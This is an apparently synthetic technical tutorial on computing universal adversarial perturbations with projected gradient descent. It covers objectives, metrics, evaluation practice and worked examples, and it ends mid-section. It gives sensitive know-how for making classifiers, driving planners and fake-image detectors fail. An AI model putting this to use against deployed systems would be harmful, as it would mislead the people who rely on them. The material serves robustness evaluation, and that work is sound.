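# Universal adversarial perturbations optimised by projected gradient descent under an l-infinity bound

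## Background: adversarial examples, the l-infinity bound and projected gradient descent

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed pattern of small changes which, added to most inputs of a machine-learning model, alters the model's output. These patterns are usually studied in image classification, where one faint texture added to thousands of unrelated photographs leads the classifier to mislabel most of them. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a general optimisation method that can compute such patterns. It makes many small changes to the pattern, each in a direction that raises the model's error, and after each one it adjusts the pattern so that no pixel value moves by more than a set limit. Researchers compute these patterns to measure how well a model withstands attack, and an attacker would compute them to make the model fail. PGD became well known for an easier problem,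 altering one input at a time, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network does this by computing a score for every label and choosing the label with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The network's parameters θ, often many millions of numbers, determine how it computes the scores from x.

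The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the network is on an input x whose correct label is y. The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters lists the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient.

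We can also differentiate the loss with respect to the input while keeping the parameters θ fixed. The resulting gradient has one entry per pixel value, which shows whether to brighten or darken that pixel to increase the loss. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this gradient with little computation.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used such gradients to search for the smallest change that would push an image into a wrong class of their choosing. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.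 Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right.

A precise definition of an adversarial example needs a limit on how much the input can change. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) define an adversarial example for a correctly classified input as any valid input within a distance ε of it that receives a different label. Which inputs qualify depends on the distance measure.

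### The l-infinity bound

The l-infinity norm of a perturbation δ, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. For an image, a coordinate is one colour value of one pixel. For example, a grey picture of three pixels might have the values 120, 5 and 250 on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), with the bound ε set to 10.

| Original value | Within 10 of the original | Also a valid pixel value |
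|---|---|---|
| 120 | 110 to 130 | 110 to 130 |
| 5 | −5 to 15 | 0 to 15 |
| 250 | 240 to 260 | 240 to 255 |

The perturbation (+10, +10, −10) changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, and its norm is still 10. The perturbation (0, +11, 0) breaks the bound even though it changes only one pixel. Because the limit applies to each pixel separately, clipping each value to the range in the last column is enough to enforce it. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) writes this as one formula, which takes the largest of the proposed value, 0 and x − ε, and then the smallest of that result, 255 and x + ε.

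In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified the l-infinity bound by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than one step in 255, so a sensible classifier should not respond to changes below that size, however many pixels they affect. This argument does not apply directly at ε = 10, where the change can be ten times that size. The bound is then justified by the observation that people hardly notice such a change in most photographs.

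The same paper explains why such small changes to each pixel can have a large effect. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε increases the score by ε × m × n. Here m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of coordinates. With ε = 10 and m = 0.01, the score rises by 0.3 for three coordinates, but by about 15,000 for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 coordinates. The l-infinity norm is 10 in both cases. Random noise changes the score very little by comparison, because its positive and negative effects tend to cancel.

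Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that a neural network behaves approximately like a weighted sum over short distances. They therefore took a single step of the full size ε along the sign of the gradient, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), and called this the fast gradient sign method. A step no larger than the smallest bit of an 8-bit image changed the label that the photograph classifier GoogLeNet gave to a test picture. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale (about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale), a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits.

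### The min-max problem and projected gradient descent

One large step trusts the gradient at the starting point all the way to the edge of the allowed region. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the natural refinement, which is to take small steps of one pixel unit, recompute the gradient after each, and clip as one goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then set attack and defence within one optimisation problem:

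minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that does the most harm to one input, with the model held fixed. The outer minimisation is the problem of adversarial training, which adjusts the parameters so that the loss stays low even under that worst perturbation. If the minimised loss were near zero, no perturbation within the bound could do any damage. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker may choose a new δ for every input.

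For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by PGD. With the gradient taken at the current point, as Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, writes it, the update for one input is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Each iteration computes the gradient of the loss at the current image, keeps only the sign of each entry, moves every pixel by the step size α in that direction, and applies the projection Π, which returns the image to the nearest allowed point. The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss, which increases the loss itself.

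The three-pixel picture illustrates the projection. Suppose that α is 4 and the signs of the gradient are plus, minus, plus. The first step gives 124, 1 and 254, which are all allowed. If the signs stay the same, the second step gives 128, −3 and 258, which clipping changes to 128, 0 and 255. If the sign for the second pixel then flips, the third step gives 132, 4 and 259, which clipping changes to 130, 4 and 255. The first pixel has now reached the limit set by ε, the third has reached white, and the second has changed direction, which is impossible in a single large step.

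For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8. Seven such steps could move a pixel 14 units from its starting value, so the bound can limit the perturbation.

### Why PGD became the standard attack, and how far the evidence goes

The loss, as a function of the input, has many separate peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one it starts near. To test how much the starting point affects the final loss, Mądry and colleagues took five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 evaluation sets and, for each, ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the bound until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at distinct peaks, about as far apart as two random points in the allowed region and in directions nearly at right angles to one another. The losses at those peaks were closely similar, with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary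 and adversarially trained networks.

If PGD reaches about the same loss from 100,000 starting points, another attack that uses only gradients of the loss probably cannot reach a much higher one. This is why the paper calls PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning the strongest attack of this kind. "Universal" here refers to the class of attacks, not to universal perturbations. The paper presents the claim as a conjecture and acknowledges that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist where gradient methods seldom find them.

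Even in the original experiments, restarts strengthened the attack although they reached similar losses. On the adversarially trained MNIST model, 40-step PGD reduced accuracy to 93.2% with one random start and to 90.4% when the attacker could keep the best of 20. A slight difference in loss can decide whether a borderline image changes its label. More recent results differ by model. *MemLoss* (2025) reports only a nominal fall in accuracy from extra restarts on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three random starts per input made PGD more successful against vision transformers and CLIP, a model that links images to text.

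Croce and Hein traced more serious failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to exactly zero when a network assigns nearly all the probability to its predicted class. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the model looks robust when it is not. To address these failures, they developed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes two improved versions of PGD. It lowered the measured accuracy of 13 of 49 published defences by more than 10 percentage points.

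The models of Mądry and colleagues held up fairly well in this test. Accuracy under attack fell from the reported 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10, and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. The most damaging single attack on the MNIST model used random search without gradients, so the model's resistance to PGD did not fully extend to other attacks. PGD is still widely used as a test and is usually more than enough for models without defences, but a high robustness score based on a single untuned run of PGD deserves suspicion.

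All of this evidence concerns per-input perturbations. Each of the 100,000 runs optimised δ to raise the loss on a single image. A universal perturbation has to raise the average loss over thousands of images, which is a different loss surface that the restart experiment did not cover.

### One perturbation for many inputs

That such patterns exist at all came as a surprise. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined a universal perturbation by two conditions. Write δ for the pattern, ε for the bound, and τ for the share of inputs that the pattern may fail to affect. Then

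1. ‖δ‖ ≤ ε;
2. for inputs x drawn at random from the data, the probability that the label of x + δ differs from the label of x is at least 1 − τ.

The paper writes v for the pattern, ξ for the bound and δ for the tolerated failures, which can confuse readers who move between it and later work. The first condition keeps the pattern small in the chosen norm, and the second makes it universal. "Universal" is a slight exaggeration, since the definition only requires the pattern to work on most inputs.

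The fooling ratio, which measures the second condition, is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when one adds the pattern. It compares the model's predictions before and after, so it needs no correct labels, and an image that the model had misclassified counts as fooled if its label changes, even to the right one. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) still uses the term in this sense. Other papers define it differently. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, counts only inputs that the model classified correctly beforehand. If a model labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and a pattern changes the label of 60 of those 80 and 18 of the other 20, the fooling ratio is 78% by the original definition and 75% by the narrower one. The gap widens as the model gets worse, so comparing published figures requires knowing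 which definition each one uses.

With an l-infinity bound of 10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached fooling ratios between 77.8% and 93.7% on six ImageNet classifiers, measured on 50,000 photographs not used to compute the patterns. Their algorithm, which was not PGD, went through a separate set of images one by one. For each image, it added the smallest change that would alter the label, then projected the running total of changes back within the bound.

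In terms of the min-max problem, a universal attacker must choose δ before seeing the input, so the maximum moves outside the average:

maximum over δ of [ the average of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] ≤ the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inequality always holds, because an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each input can also choose the same one every time. A model that withstood every per-input perturbation of size ε would therefore also withstand every universal perturbation of that size. The converse is false, because a model may resist every universal perturbation and still be fooled by perturbations computed for individual inputs.

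The universal attack is weaker than the per-input attack, but it is still a concern, mainly because it is so easy to carry out. A per-input attacker needs the exact input in advance, as *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) points out, and PGD also needs the model's gradients. Attacking 50,000 images with 40 steps each takes two million gradient computations. Someone who already has a universal pattern needs only one addition per image and, at that stage, no access to the model. Computing the pattern usually requires a model, but not necessarily the one under attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) describes computing it on a surrogate model and then applying it to every radio signal.

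The difference matters most where inputs arrive faster than an attacker can optimise, or where the attacker cannot observe the model while it runs. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested this on four planning models for self-driving cars. A single perturbation, computed beforehand and added to every camera frame, had a success rate of at least 90% against each model.

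## Choosing the objective and measuring success

A universal perturbation δ should change as many predicted labels as possible, but PGD cannot maximise the number of changed labels directly. A tiny change to δ usually leaves that number the same, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD needs a substitute objective that varies smoothly with δ and tends to rise as more labels change.

### The averaged objective

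Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, took the loss that trains the classifier in the first place and averaged it over all the inputs. For inputs x₁ to x_N with labels y₁ to y_N, and a model whose parameters θ stay fixed, the objective is

maximise over δ: J(δ) = (1/N) × [ L(θ, x₁ + δ, y₁) + … + L(θ, x_N + δ, y_N) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The same δ appears in every term. PGD raises J in small steps, each computed from a batch of inputs.

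The substitute objective works well in practice. With ε = 10 and ten passes over the same 5,000 ImageNet images, PGD on this objective cut the accuracy of the Inception-V1 network on new images from 69.7% to 19.8%, while the original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cut it to 40.7%. On VGG-16, accuracy fell to 22.5% with PGD and 36.0% with the original algorithm. The original algorithm might have caught up with more passes. The comparison also changes the objective and the optimiser together, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the objective alone.

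### Why one shared perturbation cannot beat separate ones

That a shared perturbation cannot do more damage than the separate ones in the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues takes two lines to prove. Write δ* for the best shared perturbation and δᵢ* for the best perturbation of input i alone, all under the same bound. Then

1. L(θ, xᵢ + δ*, yᵢ) ≤ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ*, yᵢ) for every i, because δ* is one of the candidates from which the attacker picks δᵢ*;
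2. averaging both sides over i shows that J(δ*) is at most the average of the separate maxima.

The average loss from a single universal perturbation can be much lower than the average from perturbations chosen separately for each image. Suppose that only two perturbations, A and B, fit within the bound. On two images, A produces losses of 3 and 0.1, while B produces 0.1 and 3. An attacker who must use the same perturbation on both images gets an average loss of 1.55, while an attacker who can use A on the first and B on the second gets 3. The two averages are equal only if a single perturbation maximises the loss on every image.

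Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, add a lower limit on the universal loss. A zero perturbation always satisfies the l-infinity bound, so the best shared perturbation gives a loss at least as high as the ordinary loss. The universal loss therefore lies between the ordinary loss and the per-input adversarial loss.

How large ε must be depends on the model and the data. Shafahi and colleagues observe that per-input perturbations of ε = 2 are often enough to degrade an ordinary ImageNet classifier considerably, whereas work on universal perturbations generally uses ε = 10. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) compared the two kinds of attack on a detector of AI-generated images, changing only a band of each picture. A single shared pattern made the detector accept about 35% of the fakes as real, and perturbations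 computed for each image fooled it more often under the same constraints.

The proof works for any loss, including one that is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so it also covers error rates. If someone proves that no perturbation of size ε can fool a model on a particular 60% of its inputs, the model will get at least 60% right under every universal perturbation of that size. Getting 60% right under per-input PGD gives no such guarantee, because the model's worst-case accuracy could be lower by an unknown amount.

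Experiments sometimes appear to break the inequality. For example, per-input PGD might cause errors on 40% of the images while a universal perturbation with the same ε causes errors on 45%. The inequality applies to the best possible perturbations, and PGD did not find the best one for at least some of the images. It may have stopped too early or run into a vanishing gradient. It also maximises the cross-entropy rather than the number of errors, and a higher cross-entropy does not always mean more errors.

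If a per-input attack causes fewer errors than the universal pattern, an evaluator should first suspect a weak per-input attack, or a mismatch in ε or in the test images, before concluding that the universal pattern is unusually strong. The remedy is to try the universal pattern as an extra candidate on every image and to count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks. The per-input error rate is then at least as high as the universal pattern's 45%.

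### Why the loss needs a cap

Cross-entropy loss grows without bound as the probability of the correct label approaches zero, so a single input can dominate the average. With two classes, the model already misclassifies an input once its loss exceeds about 0.69.

| Perturbation | Losses on the four inputs | Inputs fooled | Average loss | Average with each loss capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 10.1 | 2.3 |
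| Q | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

P scores more than three times as high as Q on the plain average, although P fools one input and Q fools all four. Mummadi and colleagues describe this as a winner-takes-all tendency, where maximising the plain average favours very confident mistakes on some inputs even if the model still classifies others correctly.

The gradient of the cross-entropy adds to the problem, because the direction of each step depends mostly on images whose labels have already changed. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of the correct label is −(1 − p), where p is the probability of that label. An image that the model still classifies correctly with p = 0.9 therefore contributes a slope of size 0.1, while one that it already gets wrong, with p = 0.01, contributes 0.99.

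Shafahi and colleagues solved the problem with the clipped cross-entropy, min(L, β), which replaces any loss above β with β. With β = 9, the order of P and Q reverses, as the last column shows. The cap has to apply to each input's loss before averaging, because capping the average would give 9 for P and 3 for Q, and P would still score higher. The clipped loss is flat above the cap, so an input whose loss has reached the cap has no further influence on δ.

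The height of the cap determines when an image stops influencing δ. At a cap of 9, the correct label has a probability of about 0.00012. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the most probable label always has a probability of at least 0.001, and an image at this cap is certainly misclassified. Mummadi and colleagues set a much lower cap of −log 0.2, or about 1.61, at which the correct label still has a probability of 0.2. In a ten-class problem that can be the highest probability, so an image may stop influencing δ before its label has changed. The advantage of a lower cap is that images drop out of the gradient soon after the model misclassifies them, which leaves more weight for the rest.

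The direct evidence for clipping comes from an experiment by Shafahi and colleagues on the ImageNet network Inception-V3. For each setting of β, they computed perturbations from five random subsets of the training images and measured accuracy on the whole validation set. The attack was more successful with β = 9 than with no cap. This is good evidence for using a cap, but they tested only one network, so 9 may not be the best value for others.

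### Losses on the raw scores

Another way to limit each input's influence is to work with the scores before the softmax, which papers call logits. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) uses a loss of this kind:

max( score of the correct label − highest score of any other label, −κ )

Here the attacker minimises the loss. If the correct label has a score of 7 and its closest rival 5, the loss is 2. If a perturbation changes the scores to 4 and 6, the loss is −2 and the model is wrong. The definition stops the loss at −κ so that an input no longer contributes to the gradient once the rival leads by κ. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) clamps its losses for the same reason. *CD-UAP* (2020), which computes patterns that affect only selected classes, prefers a logit loss because it acts directly on the score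 that the attacker wants to lower, while cross-entropy depends on the scores of all classes.

The choice between a logit loss and a capped cross-entropy seems to matter little. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) ran stochastic PGD with both losses on five ImageNet networks, with ε = 10 and β = 9, and measured the fooling ratio on 50,000 validation images.

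| Network | Clipped cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.97% | 95.23% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.70% | 88.88% |
| VGG-16 | 93.45% | 93.56% |
| VGG-19 | 92.94% | 93.87% |
| ResNet-152 | 90.75% | 90.83% |

Neither loss is better in every case, and they differ by at most 1.8 percentage points. In a broader comparison, *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) found the highest overall fooling ratios with a loss based on the cosine similarity between the model's scores before and after the perturbation. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so this loss cannot grow without limit on one input either. Losses based on the margin between two scores did consistently well in both untargeted and targeted attacks.

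### True labels or predicted labels

The objective also needs a label yᵢ for every input. Either the true label or the model's prediction for the unperturbed image is a sensible choice. Shafahi and colleagues maximise the training loss, which uses the true labels. Liu and colleagues use the model's predictions, so they can work with unlabelled photographs.

True and predicted labels differ only on images that the model misclassifies before the attack. If the model classifies a wolf as a dog, PGD with predicted labels moves the image away from "dog", and a change to "wolf" counts as a success even though it corrects the model. With true labels, PGD lowers the score of "wolf", which the model had not predicted. The image also starts with a high loss, so with an uncapped cross-entropy it takes a large share of the gradient for no benefit. It makes sense to match the labels to the metric to be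 reported, using true labels for accuracy and predicted labels for the fooling ratio.

### Targeted perturbations

A targeted attack aims to make the model assign one chosen label t, such as "sea lion", to every image. The attacker replaces yᵢ with t and minimises the average loss instead of maximising it. In PGD, switching to minimisation only reverses the sign of the step.

Minimising the cross-entropy for a target class t avoids most of the trouble described above, because the loss cannot fall below zero. Its slope is largest for images that are still far from t and shrinks as the model becomes confident of t, so the images that still need changing get the most weight. Mummadi and colleagues therefore used no cap in their targeted attacks.

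An ablation in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* is consistent with this, although it used logit losses and the Adam optimiser instead of sign steps. Clamping the score of the target "sea lion", with no other change to the loss, raised the share of images classified as sea lions by 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points on four networks and lowered it by 0.8 points on a fifth. The standard deviation over five runs was as high as 2.5 points. A clamp that also lowered the scores of competing labels gained 10.5 points on AlexNet but at most 2.4 points on the other four networks.

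An attacker can also combine objectives. The perturbations in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* move images of one chosen class to one chosen wrong label. A second loss term, the cross-entropy on all other classes, keeps their predictions intact so that the attack is harder to notice.

Published targeted fooling ratios use different denominators. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* divides by all test images, while Weng and colleagues first remove the images that belong to the target class. The choice hardly matters with 1,000 equally common classes, but with ten, a perturbation of zero on a perfect classifier would score 10% by the first method and 0% by the second.

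### Fooling ratio, accuracy and success rate

Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 images, of which the model classifies 800 correctly, and that adding δ changes the predictions as follows.

| Prediction before | Prediction after | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 240 |
| Correct | Wrong | 560 |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | 80 |
| Wrong | Another wrong label | 100 |
| Wrong | Correct | 20 |

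The three metrics give different figures for the same perturbation and model. Of 1,000 images, the model classifies 800 correctly without the perturbation. With it, 560 of those 800 become misclassified and 240 stay correct. Among the other 200, 100 change to a different wrong label and 20 become correct. The fooling ratio counts every changed label, so it is (560 + 100 + 20) / 1,000, or 68%. Accuracy under attack is (240 + 20) / 1,000, or 26%. The success rate on initially correct images is 560 / 800, or 70%.

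Shafahi and colleagues object to the fooling ratio because it rises when a perturbation corrects a mistake, as happens with 20 images here. They report accuracy instead and called the fooling ratio an uncommon metric, though Liu and colleagues have since described it as the most widely used measure for universal perturbations. The fooling ratio needs no true labels, but accuracy is better for someone who wants to know how often a system will be wrong under attack, provided that the accuracy without the attack is reported too. An accuracy of 26% under attack is a drop of 54 percentage points for a model that started at 80%, but only 4 points for one that started at 30%.

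The success rate separates errors caused by the attack from those the model makes anyway. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a study of simulated fog in aerial and satellite images, excludes initially misclassified images because they need no perturbation. *SAIPAS* applies the same restriction to its fooling rate and averages the per-class rates, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* describes its untargeted fooling ratio as the share of misclassified images, which would be 74% in the example above.

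One measure can rarely be converted exactly into another, but the drop in accuracy sets a minimum for the fooling ratio. Accuracy falls only when predicted labels change, so the fooling ratio is at least the accuracy before the attack minus the accuracy after it. In the example, this minimum is 54%, well below the true 68%. Shafahi and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 76.8% to 16.4%, which implies a fooling ratio between 60.4% and 100%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported a fooling ratio of 84.0% on a network of the same design. Because 84.0% falls within that range, it is impossible to tell from these figures alone which perturbation was stronger.

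The choice of measure can change how robust a detector appears. The shared pattern in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* got about 35% of the fakes past the detector, yet the detector's AUC was still 0.923. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake receives a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real image, and it does not depend on the detector's threshold. The high value suggests that much of the damage came from scores falling below a fixed threshold, and that a lower threshold might catch some of the missed fakes but raise more false alarms.

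One can also fix the error rate and measure the perturbation size needed to reach it. Mummadi and colleagues define universal robustness as the smallest ε at which some universal perturbation causes at least 75% errors, and they estimate it by binary search. The result was 14.9 for an undefended network with 93.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.4 for one trained on 200 ImageNet classes. These values are upper bounds on robustness, because a better optimiser might reach 75% errors with a smaller ε. The measure is useful for comparing models that all fail, or all hold up, at a single ε.

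### What a sound report includes

The perturbation must be tested on images that were not used to compute it, since PGD could fit the pattern to peculiarities of the images it was optimised on. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each pattern from 10,000 images and found only a small difference. The fooling ratio on GoogLeNet was 80.8% on those images and 78.9% on new ones, the largest gap among their six networks under the l-infinity bound. With fewer images the gap can be much wider. The test images should also be new to the model. Shafahi and colleagues found that Inception-V1, without any attack, correctly classified 76.9% of its own training images but only 69.7% of the validation images, so a comparison between the two sets would combine the effects of overfitting by the model and by the perturbation. An evaluator who tries several step sizes or values of β should choose among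 them on a third set of images.

A random-noise control shows how many labels would change under any disturbance of the same size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that random patterns changed 10% of image labels on the network CaffeNet, against 85% for a universal perturbation. Both had an l2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 2,000. A pattern that changes every colour value of a 224 by 224 image by 10 has an l2 norm of about 3,900, so their 10% may be too low as a baseline for ε = 10. A fairer control sets each coordinate to +ε or −ε at random and adds the same pattern to every image. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε is weaker because its average squared change is only a third as large.

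Results also vary between runs because different batches and starting points produce different patterns, so a single run can make a model look more robust than it is. The mean and standard deviation over about five runs show how reliable a difference between two losses or two models is. The strongest pattern is also worth reporting, since an attacker would keep that one, but the evaluator has to choose it using images outside the test set. The limited number of test images adds further uncertainty. With an error rate of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.8 percentage points for the 512 CIFAR-10 test images that Mummadi and colleagues used and about 0.4 points for the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. Using more test images narrows this margin but does not reduce the variation between runs.

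Finally, ε should be reported with its pixel scale. Shafahi and colleagues write the bound as 10, while Liu and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 1 and write the same bound as 10/255, or about 0.039. On the 0 to 1 scale, a bound of 10 would allow any change to a pixel. A subtler error is to apply the bound after software has subtracted the average colour from each image and divided by the standard deviation, which is about 0.225 on the 0 to 1 scale for ImageNet. A bound of 0.039 then lets pixels change by only about 2.2 on the 0 to 255 scale, so the model appears far more robust than it is.

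## The projected gradient algorithm, step by step

The algorithm that maximises the average loss J can be written in a few lines. Mummadi and colleagues call it stochastic PGD because each step uses a random subset of the images.

```
δ ← 0   (or random values between −ε and ε)
for each epoch:
    shuffle the images and split them into batches
    for each batch B:
        g ← average of ∇L(θ, x + δ, y) over the images (x, y) in B
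        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        δ ← clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε
return δ
```

An epoch is one pass through all the images, and a batch is the group of images used for a single update. The perturbation can start at zero, as in the runs of Liu and colleagues, or at random values. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws each starting value uniformly between −ε and ε.

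For each batch, the algorithm adds the current δ to every image, runs the model and differentiates the average loss. Because δ is added to each image, the gradient of that image's loss with respect to δ equals the gradient with respect to the perturbed image, and backpropagation computes the batch average in one pass. An image whose loss exceeds the cap of the clipped cross-entropy adds nothing to that average gradient. The model should receive only valid pixel values, so x + δ has to stay between 0 and 255.

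Using batches saves much computation. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026), a study of neural networks that correct errors in radio messages, describes a version that averages the gradient over all N samples at every step and notes that this can be demanding. With 10,000 images and 800 updates, that version would need eight million image gradients, while batches of 250 need 200,000. The gradient of a random batch matches the gradient over all the images on average, but any single batch has some random error. For batches of 250, this error is about a sixteenth of the variation between single images, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size.

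The loop can also produce targeted perturbations if the step is reversed. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), for example, uses mini-batch PGD to minimise the average cross-entropy for a target label.

### Why the step uses the sign of the gradient

Suppose that one step changes δ by d, and that no coordinate may change by more than α. For small α, the average loss rises by approximately

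g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

where g is the averaged gradient. This sum is the first-order gain. Each term involves only one coordinate of d, and the limit applies to each coordinate separately, so we can maximise the terms one at a time. The term gᵢdᵢ is largest when dᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size α, which gives α|gᵢ|. The best step is therefore d = α · sign(g), and its gain is α × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). A coordinate with a gradient of exactly zero can stay where it is.

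If the limit were on the l2 norm of the step, the best direction would be the gradient itself. Moving one pixel further would then reduce how far the others could move, so pixels with larger gradients should move further. Under an l-infinity limit, moving one pixel doesn't restrict the others, so even a pixel with a tiny gradient should move the full distance.

The argument is exact only where the loss depends on the input through a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues note that this holds for logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier. They trained one to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, and a single sign step with ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network the gradient changes with δ, so PGD takes many small steps.

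### Why clipping is an exact projection

After a step, some coordinates of δ may lie outside the bound. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define the projection as the allowed point nearest to the current one in ordinary (l2) distance. If v is the pattern after the step, the projection is the v′ that minimises

(v′₁ − v₁)² + (v′₂ − v₂)² + … + (v′ₙ − vₙ)², subject to −ε ≤ v′ᵢ ≤ ε for every i

Here too each term involves a single coordinate. If vᵢ is between −ε and ε, setting v′ᵢ = vᵢ makes the term zero. If vᵢ is above ε, the nearest allowed value is ε, and if it is below −ε, the nearest is −ε. Clipping each coordinate to this range therefore gives the exact nearest allowed point. In code, this is min(max(v, −ε), ε).

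The projection clips each coordinate to [−ε, ε], which gives the nearest pattern within the bound. Scaling down the whole pattern can also satisfy the bound, but it generally moves the pattern farther. With ε = 10, clipping turns (12, −3, 12, −12) into (10, −3, 10, −10), a Euclidean distance of 3.46. Multiplying by 10/12 gives (10, −2.5, 10, −10), a distance of 3.50, because it also shrinks the second coordinate, which was already within the bound. For an l2 bound, scaling is the correct projection.

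### An example with four pixels

This example uses two images, A and B, of four pixels each, with ε = 10 and α = 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the gradients stay constant.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for image A | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gradient for image B | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Sign of the average | + | − | + | − |
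| δ after step 1 | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| δ after step 2 | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 |
| δ after step 3, before clipping | 12 | −12 | 12 | −12 |
| δ after step 3, after clipping | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |

The first-order gain for image A is 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.3 = 6. For image B it is −1 + 4 + 3 + 5 = 11. The average is 8.5, which is the highest value any shared pattern within the bound can reach with these constant gradients.

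Separate perturbations would follow the signs of each image's gradient and gain 12 on A and 13 on B, an average of 12.5. The shared pattern loses 4 points because the two gradients have opposite signs on pixels 1 and 4. On pixel 1 it follows A's sign, which slightly reduces the gain on B. On pixel 4 it follows B's sign and darkens the pixel, because B's gradient is larger there than A's. Sharing loses nothing on pixels 2 and 3, where the signs agree.

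The example also shows why the algorithm averages the gradients before taking the sign. If it took the sign of each image's gradient first, the plus and minus for pixel 1 would cancel, even though brightening that pixel helps the attack on A six times as much as it hurts the attack on B. Successive steps can cancel in a similar way when batches are very small, and Liu and colleagues traced some weak patterns to this.

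### What differs from per-input PGD

The sign step and the clip are the same as in the per-input attack of Mądry and colleagues, which starts afresh for every image. Seven steps on each of 250 images require 1,750 image gradients and produce 250 perturbations, one for each image.

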